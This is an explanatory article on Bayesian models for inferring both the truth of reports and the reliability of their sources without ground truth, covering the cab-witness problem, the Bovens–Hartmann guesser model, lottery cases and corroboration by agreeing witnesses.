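# Inferring how reliable sources are and whether their reports are true, without ground truth

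## The problem: two unknowns and one set of reports

Inferring reliability without ground truth means working out what is true and which sources to believe, using only the sources' reports. A source is anyone or anything that makes reports, such as a witness, a medical test, a worker paid to label photographs, or an AI model that grades another model's answers. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the reports.

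Suppose a stranger, Michael, says that Valium, a sedative, is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. A hearer who can't ask a pharmacist has to judge both whether the claim is true and how much to trust Michael in future. These judgments depend on each other, because the claim is some reason to think better of Valium as a cough remedy if Michael is a reliable source, and some reason to think worse of Michael if it is as wrong as it sounds.

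People do seem to reason in both directions. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), volunteers read the Valium remark and others like it, and rated each speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading his claim. Expected claims, such as advice to drink plenty for a cough, raised the ratings by roughly half a point on average, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.1 points. When the team repeated the experiment with paid online participants, expected claims again raised the ratings, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The evidence that plausible claims increase trust in a speaker is therefore stronger than the evidence that implausible claims reduce it.

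### When the hearer knows the reliability

The hypothesis is the claim in question. Its prior is the probability the hearer gives it before considering the report, and its posterior is the probability the hearer gives it afterwards. A source's reliability is the probability that its report is correct.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, worked through a well-known example. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and the court, having tested her in similar conditions, knows that she names either colour correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs such revisions, is simplest in odds:

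$$\frac{P(\text{Blue}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{Green}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{Blue})}{P(\text{Green})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{Blue})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{Green})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4. The posterior odds are therefore 12 to 17, a 41% probability that the cab was Blue, so it was more likely Green even though the witness is good.

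Most people find this hard to accept. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave 52 people the same problem with the colours exchanged, and their median answer was 80%. That answer confuses reliability, the chance of a correct report given the colour of the cab, with the posterior, the chance of a colour given the report. Every later model keeps the two apart. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 29 Blue, 12 rightly and 17 wrongly, because there are so many Green cabs for her to get wrong.

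For a source that is equally good on both answers, with reliability *r*, the likelihood ratio is *r*/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the report is no more informative than a coin toss. Below 0.5, a report of "Blue" is evidence for Green. Such a source is anti-reliable, meaning that it is wrong more often than right, and its reports are informative once the hearer reverses them. A witness who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the hearer knows which of them is speaking. Collins and colleagues found hints that people do reverse such reports. When participants learned that a claim came from a disreputable speaker (in one version, a drug addict named Michael), they believed it less than they had before hearing who made it, by 0.7 points out of 10 in one experiment and 1.7 in the other.

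### When the reliability is unknown too

The court tested its witness. Michael's hearer cannot, and so has a second unknown.

A diagram of the problem has three nodes: the hypothesis, the source's reliability and the report. Arrows run to the report from both the hypothesis and reliability, because what a source says depends on the facts and on the quality of the source. There is no arrow between the hypothesis and reliability because the two are assumed to be independent before any report arrives, so learning one would give the hearer no information about the other. For most claims this is hard to dispute. Whether Valium helps a cough, for example, has no bearing on what sort of person Michael is. But the assumption can fail, as it does for the hypothesis that all human beings suffer from confirmation bias, whose truth would make every human witness to it a little less reliable.

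Once the report is in, the witness's reliability and the cab's colour are no longer independent. Suppose the court never tested the witness in the cab case. It knows only that half of all witnesses are sharp and name the colour correctly 95% of the time, while the other half are weak and do so 65% of the time. The average is still 80%. Suppose also that there are 800 such accidents, 120 with Blue cabs and 680 with Green, and that half of each group have a sharp witness. The table counts the cases in which the witness says "Blue".

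| | Sharp witness | Weak witness |
|---|---|---|
| Cab was Blue | 57 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Cab was Green | 17 of 340 | 119 of 340 |

That makes 232 reports of "Blue", and in 96 of them the cab was Blue. The posterior is 41% again, so for a single report only the average reliability matters. But the report is also evidence about the witness's reliability. Sharp witnesses made 74 of the 232 reports, so the probability that she is sharp falls from 50% to 32%. It falls because "Blue" was an unlikely report, and weak witnesses make unlikely reports more often. The court's trust in her, meaning its estimate of her reliability, drops from 80% to about 75%.

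The rows show that the report makes the two unknowns dependent. Before the report, half the witnesses were sharp whether the cab was Blue or Green. Among the cases where the witness says "Blue", 59% of the witnesses are sharp if the cab was Blue and only one in eight if it was Green, so evidence about the cab's colour is now also evidence about whether she is sharp.

This pattern is usually called explaining away. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) illustrates it with a farm. Spring fertilizer and summer weather are independent, but after an extremely good crop, learning that the weather was wonderful makes it less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertilizer, because the weather already accounts for the crop. The witness's report of "Blue" likewise has two competing explanations, that the cab was Blue or that the witness is unreliable,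 and evidence for one makes the other less likely.

A report's truth and its source's poor reliability are competing explanations for the report, so the probabilities of truth and good reliability rise and fall together. This resembles an example in *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), in which combustion requires both flammable material and an ignition source. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect an ignition source.

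Whether a report raises or lowers trust in its source depends on the hearer's prior. If the source is equally accurate on both answers, trust rises when the hearer already thought the reported answer more likely than not, and falls when the hearer thought it less likely than not. At 50–50, the hearer learns nothing about the source from one report, because the hearer expects good and bad sources alike to say "Blue" half the time.

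Unknown reliability also affects how much a second report should change our beliefs. If two untested witnesses, whose reliabilities are independent, both say "Blue", the probability that the cab was Blue rises to 74%. If one untested witness says "Blue" twice, after two separate looks at the cab, it rises only to 65%, because if the witness is unreliable, both reports are. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the same effect in a model of claims that circulate between people and AI systems. In the model, separate observations from one source are dependent because they share that source's reliability, and a report that only relays an earlier observation adds no evidence.

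### The urn

Psychologists have studied belief revision for decades using a simpler version of this problem. There are two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. The experimenter picks one without saying which, draws a ball, shows it, puts it back and draws again. The participant, who knows the proportions in each urn, must judge which urn it is. The urn corresponds to the hypothesis, each ball to a report, and the share of the majority colour to the source's reliability, which is known, as it is for the tested witness.

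If the participant isn't told the proportions, they no longer know how much a red ball should count, because a draw from an urn that is 90% red gives very different evidence from a draw from one that is 55% red. If they might also systematically mistake red for blue and blue for red, they are in the same position as a hearer facing a source of unknown reliability, which may even be anti-reliable.

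Seven apparently red balls in ten draws fit two explanations equally well: the urn is 70% red and the colours are seen correctly, or it is 70% blue and the colours are seen reversed. No number of further draws will separate the two. Only something the participant believed beforehand could, such as that people can usually tell red from blue.

### Outcomes and expectations

One way around this problem is to look inside the urn and check the report. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes two strategies for estimating how good one's evidence is. In outcome-based updating, the receiver learns how reliable a source is by checking its past reports against known outcomes, as the court did when it tested the witness. In expectation-based updating, the receiver judges reliability by how well the reports fit what they already believe. Michael's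 hearer can use only this second strategy.

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, explain the first strategy with pregnancy tests. Time reveals who was pregnant. Someone who keeps records can then count how often the test was positive for women who were pregnant and how often it was negative for women who were not, and those two frequencies describe the test's reliability. The catch is that the method treats the outcomes as certain. Nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a growing belly and later a baby, and a determined sceptic can ask why anyone should trust *those* observations completely, and so on without end. von Sydow and colleagues take the regress seriously as philosophy but keep the distinction on practical grounds, which seems right. A test of unknown quality and a baby are not on the same footing.

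In expectation-based updating, the hearer judges a source's reliability by comparing its reports with the hearer's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If they are, the hearer will downgrade the sources that could have corrected them. But the strategy is hard to do without, because for many reports the hearer never learns the outcome.

Some models of testimony avoid having two unknowns by holding reliability fixed. David Schum, who studied legal evidence, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed such models in the 1980s. In these models, a report changes the probability of the hypothesis but not the source's reliability, as in the original cab problem. Other models treat reliability as a second unknown, which the same report also revises. Two models of this kind dominate the philosophical literature. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a source is either always right or guessing.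 In Erik Olsson's, the hearer has a probability distribution over every level of reliability, from always right to always wrong.

### Who met the problem, and why

Philosophers encountered this problem in studying testimony. People learn so much from others that if nobody can say when to believe a stranger, much ordinary knowledge is in doubt. Medical statisticians encountered it in evaluating diagnostic tests. The definitive test for a disease may be invasive, risky or expensive, and *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* points out that using it on apparently healthy people is neither practical nor ethical. Without its results, there is no standard for checking the accuracy of other tests. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which observers make errors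 and the patient's true response is unavailable. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model uses reports on many items together, which provide far more evidence than a single remark from a stranger.

Machine-learning researchers ran into the problem when they began paying strangers to label data. The natural way to combine the labels, a majority vote, fails when several novices make the same mistake and outvote the one expert. Giving the expert more weight requires knowing who the expert is, which seems to require the correct labels. The field often uses "raters" for sources that label or compare many items, and some raters are now language models that judge the output of other models. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of such judges, traces the methods for combining many raters' labels back to Dawid and Skene. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026)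 examines how far to trust a panel of such judges on a particular item when nobody has the correct answer.

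## A witness who is either always right or guessing

In the simplest model that revises belief and trust together, a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and gives reports that don't depend on the truth. The hearer doesn't know which. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) applies this assumption to scientific instruments that may not be working, and the book *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) applies it to witnesses.

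The model has three parameters. The prior probability of the hypothesis is *h*, and the prior probability that the source is reliable is *r*. The randomization parameter, *a*, is the probability that an unreliable source gives a positive report (one that asserts the hypothesis), whether or not the hypothesis is true. A metal detector with a loose wire might beep half the time, so *a* is 0.5. If it has jammed and beeps constantly, *a* is 1, and if its battery is flat, *a* is 0. In this model, trust is the hearer's probability that the source is reliable.

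### One report

A positive report can come about in three ways. The hypothesis may be true and the source reliable, which has probability *hr*. The source may be guessing and happen to be right, with probability *h*(1 − *r*)*a*, or guessing and wrong, with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*. A reliable source never asserts a false hypothesis, so there is no fourth way. The two guessing terms add up to *a*(1 − *r*), and the total probability of a positive report is *hr* + *a*(1 − *r*). Bayes' rule then gives each posterior as a share of that total:

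$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})=\frac{h\,(r+a(1-r))}{hr+a(1-r)}\qquad P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{report})=\frac{hr}{hr+a(1-r)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, with *h* = 0.3, *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5. Of the 300 true ones, reliable sources assert 150 and guessers assert 75. Of the 700 false ones, reliable sources assert none and guessers assert 175. That makes 400 positive reports, of which 225 are true and 150 come from reliable sources. A positive report therefore raises belief in the hypothesis from 30% to 56% and lowers trust in the source from 50% to 37.5%.

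The same report can make a claim more likely to be true and its source less likely to be reliable. After this report, there is a 37.5% chance that the source is always right, in which case the claim is certain. In the other 62.5% of cases the source is guessing, and the claim keeps its prior of 30%. The weighted average is 56%.

Whether trust rises or falls after a positive report depends only on *h* and *a*. A reliable source makes a positive report exactly when the hypothesis is true, so with probability *h*, while a guesser makes one with probability *a*. If *h* is larger, a reliable source is more likely than a guesser to make the report, so trust goes up. Formally, the second posterior exceeds *r* exactly when *h* > *hr* + *a*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *h* > *a*. The earlier rule, that trust rises if the hearer already thought the claim more likely than not, is the case where *a*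 is 0.5.

Belief in the hypothesis has no such threshold. A positive report always raises it if the source has any chance of being reliable, because the likelihood ratio, 1 + *r*/(*a*(1 − *r*)), is then above 1. The possibility that the source is guessing can't make the report count against the hypothesis, because a guess carries no information.

An instrument often reports on a consequence of the hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself, and the 2002 version of the model allows for this. If all three numbers are 0.5, a positive report on the hypothesis raises belief in it from 50% to 75%. If the instrument instead reports on a consequence that holds 75% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 25% of the time when it is false, a positive report raises that belief to only 62.5%.

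People's judgments change roughly as the model predicts. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, asked 100 people how likely the UK stock market was to crash within six months and how reliable economists were. The average answers were 32% and 60 out of 100. After reading one economist's prediction of a crash, participants thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable, as did a second group of 100. A likely claim, that Norway's salmon population would grow, raised trust in the biologist who made it only slightly. With *a* at 0.5 and the participants' own starting figures, the model predicts that a single report would raise trust in her from 73% to 81%. Perhaps participants trusted her somewhat less because she declared herself "completely certain". In the Valium experiments, by contrast, plausible claims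 affected trust more dependably than implausible ones, so the evidence supports the directions of the model's predictions better than their sizes.

### How much depends on the guesser

A common default for *a* is 0.5, and the choice matters a good deal. Here is the same example for other values of *a*, with *h* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5.

| *a* | Belief after the report | Trust after the report |
|---|---|---|
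| 0.1 | 82.5% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 46% | 23% |

The claim and the hearer's initial trust are the same in every row. If a broken detector rarely beeps, a beep is good evidence that the detector works and that there is metal underfoot, but it is much weaker evidence if a broken detector always beeps. So a hearer who has no idea how an unreliable source behaves can't say whether the report should raise trust to 75% or cut it to 23%.

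The equations also assume that the hypothesis and the source's reliability are independent before the report arrives. Bovens and Hartmann worked out a case where they are dependent. Scientists trust an instrument because of a theory about how it works, and that theory may belong to the same body of ideas as the hypothesis they are testing. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior of 10%, and the theory of the instrument is 80% likely if the hypothesis is true and 20% likely if it is false. Trust then starts at 26%. With *a* at 0.5, a positive report raises belief to 20% and lowers trust to just under 18%. If the theory were equally probable but independent of the hypothesis, belief would reach only 16% and trust would fall to 7%.

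So an improbable hypothesis gains more from an instrument whose theory is related to it, but if the hypothesis was probable to begin with, an instrument with independent support is better.

### The lottery

The comparison of *h* with *a* bears on an old dispute about miracles. Robert Fogelin and J. L. Mackie, following David Hume, argued that a sufficiently improbable story counts against the person who tells it. Fogelin imagined a man called Henry who reports meeting one celebrity after another, until the improbability of his reports ruins his credibility. Richard Price had already offered a counterexample in 1767. People believe a newspaper that prints the winning number in a lottery, no matter how unlikely that number was to win.

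McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, works out when the improbability of a report should count against the witness. In her first case, a fair lottery has 100 tickets, and a witness who must name a winner has a 75% chance of naming the right one. If he is wrong, he is equally likely to name any of the 99 losing tickets. When he says that ticket 1 won, the probability that it did rises from 1% to 75%, and the probability that he is right stays at 75%. He had to name some ticket, and all were equally improbable, so his choice of ticket 1 is no sign of error.

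The Bovens–Hartmann model gives the same result for trust, provided the hearer chooses a sensible value for *a*. A guesser who picks one of 100 tickets names ticket 1 with probability *a* = 0.01, which equals *h*, the prior probability that ticket 1 won, so trust doesn't change. With *r* at 0.75, belief that ticket 1 won rises to just over 75%, and the small excess is the chance that the witness guessed and happened to be right.

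If a hearer left *a* at 0.5, trust would instead drop from 75% to under 6%, and the probability that ticket 1 won would rise only to about 7%. The right value of *a* depends on what else the source could have said. A value of 0.5 is correct if someone asks "Did ticket 1 win?" and an unreliable witness answers yes or no at random. But if the question is "Which ticket won?", a guesser has 100 possible answers and is as unlikely to name ticket 1 as an honest witness is.

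McGrew contrasts the fair lottery with one in which ticket 1 has a 75% chance of winning and the other 99 tickets share the remaining 25%. If the same witness names ticket 2, the probability that he is telling the truth falls from 75% to 43%. She calls such an outcome improbable "by type", meaning its prior is lower than it would be if all outcomes were equally likely. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, *h* is about 0.0025 while *a* is still 0.01, so trust must fall, and the model also gives 43%.

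The same distinction applies outside lotteries. A story about seeing a neighbour walk a collie named Daisy is improbable only because it is so specific, and any other ordinary story told in the same detail would be as improbable. A story about seeing the neighbour walk an elephant named Daisy is different because people invent or imagine elephants in the street more often than they meet them, which is what it means for *a* to exceed *h*.

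On this analysis, Fogelin is wrong to count improbability as such against the witness. But Price's lottery doesn't fully answer Fogelin, because a miracle is plausibly improbable by type, and reporting one should somewhat reduce a witness's credibility. McGrew adds that a witness can lose credibility without being disbelieved. In the weighted lottery, the witness who names ticket 2 loses a good deal of trust, yet his report raises the probability that ticket 2 won from 0.25% to 43%. Someone who dismissed the report because it lowered their trust in him would be misusing the result. McGrew also concedes that *a* is sometimes hard to estimate, because the hearer has no clear idea how many false stories the witness could have told.

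### What the model leaves out

McGrew accepts the model's answer for the fair lottery but objects to the randomization parameter, because it has to combine facts about the situation, such as the number of tickets, with facts about the witness, such as honesty and eyesight, and the hearer has no way to revise it. In one of McGrew's examples, the announcer's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her to make her name it. If ticket 1 loses and she speaks falsely, there is a 40% chance that she names it. The probability that she is telling the truth drops from 75% to 8% when she announces ticket 1, and rises to 83% when she announces any other ticket, against her own interest.

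McGrew may be right that Bovens and Hartmann give no guidance for a case like this, but their equations can represent it. If *a* is 0.4 for the brother's ticket, the other 0.6 is divided equally among the remaining 99, and *r* is 0.75, the model gives an 8% probability that the brother's ticket won when the witness names it, and 83% for any other ticket she names. McGrew's objection that *a* is fixed seems stronger to me, because a hearer who doesn't know about the threat at first can't discover it by revising *a*.

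The model also leaves out partial accuracy. No real witness is always right, and those who make mistakes usually still do better than guessing. For a single report, this omission hardly affects belief. A source that has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise tosses a coin is right 80% of the time, like the witness in the cab case, and its report of "Blue" leads to the same 41% probability that the cab was blue. But the omission does affect trust. The probability that the source is reliable falls from 60% to 31%, so its expected accuracy on the next cab falls from 80% to about 66%. In the model with sharp and weak witnesses, the same report lowered expected accuracy only to 75%. The further apart the two possible accuracies are, the more one surprising report changes the hearer's trust.

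A contradiction has the most drastic effect. If the witness says that the cab was Blue and later says that it was Green, the probability that she is reliable drops to zero, however high it was before, because a source that is always right can't contradict itself. Nothing she says afterwards can raise that probability, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Both reports must then be guesses, so the probability that the cab was Blue returns to its prior. But a real witness who misspeaks and corrects herself may well have seen the cab.

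Systematic lying is missing too. In the Valium experiments, people believed a claim less after learning that a disreputable speaker had made it, and in this model a positive report can never have that effect. One remedy, which Olsson discussed in 2005, is to add a third condition, the liar, who always asserts the opposite of the truth. If *l* is the prior probability that the source is a liar, the posterior of the hypothesis becomes

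$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})=\frac{h\,(r+a(1-r-l))}{hr+(1-h)\,l+a(1-r-l)}$$

A positive report now raises belief only if *r* is greater than *l*. In the original example, moving 10 percentage points from guessing to lying reduces the posterior from 56% to 50%. The report also raises the probability that the source is a liar from 10% to 17%.

Defenders of the model usually say that it describes the hearer's ignorance, not how people produce testimony. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, distinguish strictly between a source's true behaviour, which may be unknowable, and what the hearer knows about it. A hearer who knows nothing about how an unreliable witness goes wrong has no reason to expect her reports to follow the truth or to oppose it, and treating them as random is a convenient way to express that.

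This is a good reason to model an unreliable source as a guesser, but it doesn't justify setting *a* at 0.5. Haenni and Hartmann describe 21 models of sources, including models of partly accurate sources and occasional liars. In one model, the source is always right when reliable, and nothing is known about how it behaves when unreliable. They analyse this model with Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalization of probability theory in which evidence can leave some belief uncommitted. For a hearer with a definite prior, their formula gives the same posterior as the Bovens–Hartmann model with *a* at 1, which is 46% in the example above. On that analysis, a hearer who knows nothing about how a source behaves when unreliable should give its positive report no more weight than if it always said yes when unreliable. Setting *a* at 0.5 further assumes that an unreliable source is as likely to deny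 the hypothesis as to assert it.

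## Why agreement can restore trust

In the running example, where *h* is 0.3 and *r* and *a* are both 0.5, one witness's report raised belief in her claim to 56% and cut trust in her from 50% to 37.5%. Suppose a second witness, with the same *r* and *a*, makes the same claim. Their reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one report gives no further information about the other.

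Of 1,600 such claims, 480 are true. Each witness asserts a true claim with probability 0.75 and a false one with probability 0.25. They therefore agree in asserting 270 of the true claims and 70 of the 1,120 false ones. A claim that both assert is true with probability 270/340, or 79%. The first witness is reliable in 180 of those 340 cases, so the probability that she is reliable is 53%, slightly higher than before she spoke.

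The rule for a single report explains why trust recovers. A positive report raises trust in its source if the hearer's belief in the claim was already higher than *a*. Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order, so the hearer can count the second witness's report first. That report raises belief in the claim to 56%, which is above *a* (50%), so the first witness's report then raises trust in her.

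Each further independent source who agrees multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio. After *k* positive reports,

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid k\text{ reports})}{P(\text{false}\mid k\text{ reports})}=\frac{h}{1-h}\left(1+\frac{r}{a(1-r)}\right)^{k}$$

Restoring trust takes more witnesses when the claim is less likely. If *h* is 0.1 instead of 0.3, one report cuts trust from 50% to 17%. A second agreeing witness raises trust in each of them to 33%, a third to exactly 50%, and a fourth to 60%.

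McGrew describes later witnesses as "giving back" the credibility that the first one lost. In one of her lottery examples, ticket 1 has a 75% chance of winning and the first witness has a personal interest in naming it, but names ticket 2. The probability that this witness is telling the truth falls from 82.5% to 56%. Then a second witness, who has no stake in the result and a 75% chance of telling the truth, independently names ticket 2 as well. The probability that both are right rises to 99.7%, because two people who are wrong will seldom name the same wrong ticket.

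### One source twice, or two sources once

If the hearer can't find a second witness, she can ask the first one again. A reliable witness repeats her answer. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, an unreliable witness guesses afresh each time, so the probability that she says yes twice is *a*². With the original numbers, two positive reports from one witness bring belief to 68% and trust in that witness to 55%. Positive reports from two witnesses bring belief to 79%.

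Here the second witness is better, as most people would expect. But Bovens and Hartmann proved that she isn't always. These are the likelihood ratios for the two cases:

$$\text{one source twice: }\;1+\frac{r}{a^{2}(1-r)}\qquad\text{two sources: }\;\left(1+\frac{r}{a(1-r)}\right)^{2}$$

To compare them, expand the square, subtract 1 from both sides and multiply both by *a*²(1 − *r*)/*r*. The first becomes 1 and the second becomes 2*a* + *r*/(1 − *r*). So one source repeating itself confirms more than two independent sources exactly when

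$$2a+\frac{r}{1-r}<1$$

The condition does not depend on the prior probability of the hypothesis. It can hold only if *a* and *r* are both below 0.5, meaning that the hearer thinks the source is probably unreliable and that unreliable sources say yes less than half the time.

Let *h* be 0.3, and *r* and *a* both 0.2. The left side is then 0.65. One source saying yes twice raises belief in the hypothesis to 76%, while two sources saying yes once each raise it to only 68%. Out of 1,000 cases, a single source says yes twice in about 70 where the hypothesis is true and 22 where it is false. Two sources both say yes in about 39 true cases and 18 false ones. Using two sources removes far more agreement in true cases than in false ones, because even when the hypothesis is true, at least one of the two is probably a guesser, and guessers here usually say no. A guesser says yes twice only 4% of the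 time, so when a single source does so, trust in it rises from 20% to 65%.

This contradicts the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bayesians had thought they could prove the thesis. John Earman, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach measured variety by how little one result leads us to expect the next. In the example, after one positive report, the chance that the next report is also positive is 42% if it comes from the same source and 26% if it comes from a different one. Two positive reports from the same source are therefore less varied by this measure, yet they confirm the hypothesis more. The earlier proofs assumed that a true hypothesis guarantees the evidence. The posterior is then the prior divided by the probability of the evidence, so evidence that was less expected must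 confirm more. The assumption fails for an unreliable instrument, which can give a wrong reading even when the hypothesis is true.

Variety can also mean testing different consequences of a hypothesis, but then a second positive report from the same instrument can make the hypothesis *less* probable. Suppose that *h* and *r* are 0.5, a broken instrument gives a positive reading 90% of the time, and each of two consequences holds 40% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. A positive reading on the first consequence raises belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 57%, but a positive reading on the second lowers it to 54%. Each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so an instrument that reports both is probably broken. Trust in it falls from 50% to 22% after the first reading and to under 10% after the second. Bovens and Hartmann showed that belief in the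 hypothesis can't fall this way if a separate, independent instrument tests the second consequence, or if the same instrument retests the first.

### Do unreliable sources guess afresh?

All these results for a repeating source depend on its guessing anew each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that scientific evidence rarely goes wrong this way. For example, an economist might want to know whether generous unemployment benefits cause unemployment, and compute the correlation between the two across several countries. The correlation may be misleading, perhaps because some third factor drives both. If she runs the same command on the same data again, she will get the same number, and nobody would trust the correlation more because of it. Yet in the Bovens–Hartmann model the second result does increase trust in the correlation, because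 an unreliable procedure might have given a different number.

Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a hidden, systematic error. An exact repetition would have reproduced it, so they wanted a measurement by a different group with a different detector. The cause turned out to be a defect in OPERA's equipment.

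So Claveau changes one assumption and treats an unreliable source as biased, meaning that it either always says yes, with probability *a*, or always says no. The results for one report, or for two independent sources, stay the same. But a second report from the same source now adds no information, since reliable and biased sources both repeat themselves. In the example with *r* and *a* both at 0.2, a source that says yes twice leaves belief at 49%, the same as after its first report, while two independent sources that say yes still raise it to 68%. When full independence is compared with full dependence, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds for all values of *r* and *a* that leave some doubt about the sources.

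Bovens and Hartmann had already conceded part of this, noting that consistent readings are worthless as evidence if an instrument accurately measures the wrong thing. The two models describe different faults, and we can usually tell which is more likely. A tired witness or an instrument with a loose wire may well give a different result next time, while a bribed witness or a flawed method will probably give the same one.

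Most real sources are neither fully independent nor fully dependent, so Claveau then introduces a number *d* that runs from 0, for sources that share one state of reliability, to 1, for independent sources. The thesis fails again for some intermediate values of *d*, but only when *r* is below about 0.18. For example, if *r* is 0.05 and *a* is 0.1, two positive reports multiply the odds by 2.3 when the sources are fully independent, but by 3.1 when *d* is 0.7.

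This exception seems to come from how Claveau fills in the values between the two extremes. In the example, learning that one source is biased towards yes *raises* the probability that the other is reliable, from 5% to 17%, which is odd for sources that are meant to be partially dependent. In a simpler model, the two sources share their state with probability 1 − *d* and are otherwise independent. Confirmation then always increases with *d*, so the thesis holds.

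### Too odd not to be true

Two witnesses see a line-up of *n* suspects, all equally likely to be guilty beforehand, and both pick out the same man. Does the size of the line-up matter? The prior, *h*, is 1/*n*, and a guesser picks any particular suspect with probability *a* = 1/*n*. With *r* at 0.5, the results are:

| Suspects | Belief after one witness | Belief after two | Trust in each after two |
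|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 88.9% | 67% |
| 10 | 55% | 93.1% | 85% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99.0% | 98% |

A longer line-up always makes a single witness's accusation less credible, but when two witnesses name the same man, it eventually makes their accusation more credible, even though he was less likely to be guilty to begin with. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too odd not to be true" reasoning in *Testimony*, a chapter of their 2003 book. Two witnesses who are guessing will agree on one of 100 suspects only once in 100 times, so if they do agree, most likely at least one of them saw the culprit.

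The posterior odds, (*n* + 1)²/(*n* − 1), dip slightly at three suspects because adding the third suspect halves the prior odds, from 1:1 to 1:2, but raises the likelihood ratio only from 9 to 16. After that, the likelihood ratio grows faster than the prior odds shrink.

For other values of *r*, the low point comes at 1 + 1/*r* suspects, so the dip is longer and deeper when the hearer barely trusts the witnesses. If *r* is 0.1, belief after two agreeing witnesses is 60% with two suspects and 33% with eleven, and it doesn't return to 60% until there are about 100. In the survey article *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2010) expect most people to find the witnesses more convincing in a longer line-up, but add that the posterior falls because the prior does. In this model, the posterior falls only up to the low point and then rises.

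A 2002 exchange over the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen concerned this effect. Olsson (2002), in *Corroborating Testimony, Probability and Surprise*, attributed to Cohen the view that when witnesses agree, the less probable their claim was beforehand, the more probable it is afterwards. Olsson argued that the opposite is true in the most straightforward case. This could happen if *a* stays the same whatever the claim. With *r* and *a* at 0.5, two agreeing witnesses multiply the odds by 9, so a claim that starts at 50% ends at 90%, one that starts at 10% ends at 50%, and one that starts at 1% ends at 8%. Olsson did find "a grain of truth" in Cohen's view, for special circumstances in which the agreement itself is surprising.

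Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002) replied in *Too odd (not) to be true?* that there was much more than a grain of truth in Cohen's claim. They doubted that Cohen had meant what Olsson attributed to him. They also pointed out that Cohen was discussing independent witnesses, while the witnesses in Olsson's model were not independent in the standard sense. Olsson (2002) accepted in *Corroborating Testimony and Ignorance* that they had improved his model, but maintained that their defence of Cohen failed.

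McGrew's distinction between fair and weighted lotteries suggests when each conclusion is right, whatever Cohen meant. If a claim is improbable only because it is one of many possible answers, agreement can more than make up for the low prior. If it is improbable because of the kind of claim it is, and unreliable witnesses would assert it just as often as a likelier claim, a lower prior means a lower posterior.

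The two sides also disagreed about whether agreement *corroborates* a less probable statement more strongly. Olsson argued that it does not, and Bovens and colleagues objected that his argument depended on how he measured corroboration. With the same figures, the choice of measure changes the result. Agreement adds 40 percentage points to a claim that starts at 50% or 10%, but only 7 to one that starts at 1%. Measured as a ratio, the gains are 1.8-fold, fivefold and more than eightfold, so the gain grows as the prior falls. Measured by the likelihood ratio, all three claims gain equally.

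### Checking the instrument

The hearer can also test the source on questions whose answers are already known, instead of asking for another report on the same question. Archaeologists, for example, can check a dating technique on objects with dates chiselled into them. In the running example, suppose the source answers two such test questions correctly, and a guesser would get each right half the time. Trust in the source rises from 50% to 80%, and its original report now supports a belief of 79%. In this case, the two checks have exactly the same effect as a second independent witness.

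Often there are no known answers, and the only check is another instrument that may also be faulty. In Bovens and Hartmann's model of this case, the instrument under test and a more trusted one, the calibrator, give the same answers to two new questions. If the calibrator has an 80% chance of being reliable and each shared answer was 50% likely beforehand, belief in the original hypothesis rises from 56% to 77%, close to the 79% reached with known answers.

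But agreement can also reduce trust when the other source is doubtful and the answers are implausible. Suppose the calibrator has only a 60% chance of being reliable, and the two instruments agree on two answers that were each only 10% likely. Belief then drops from 56% to 40%, because a broken calibrator and a broken instrument would both give those answers fairly often, while two working ones would do so only if two improbable things were true.

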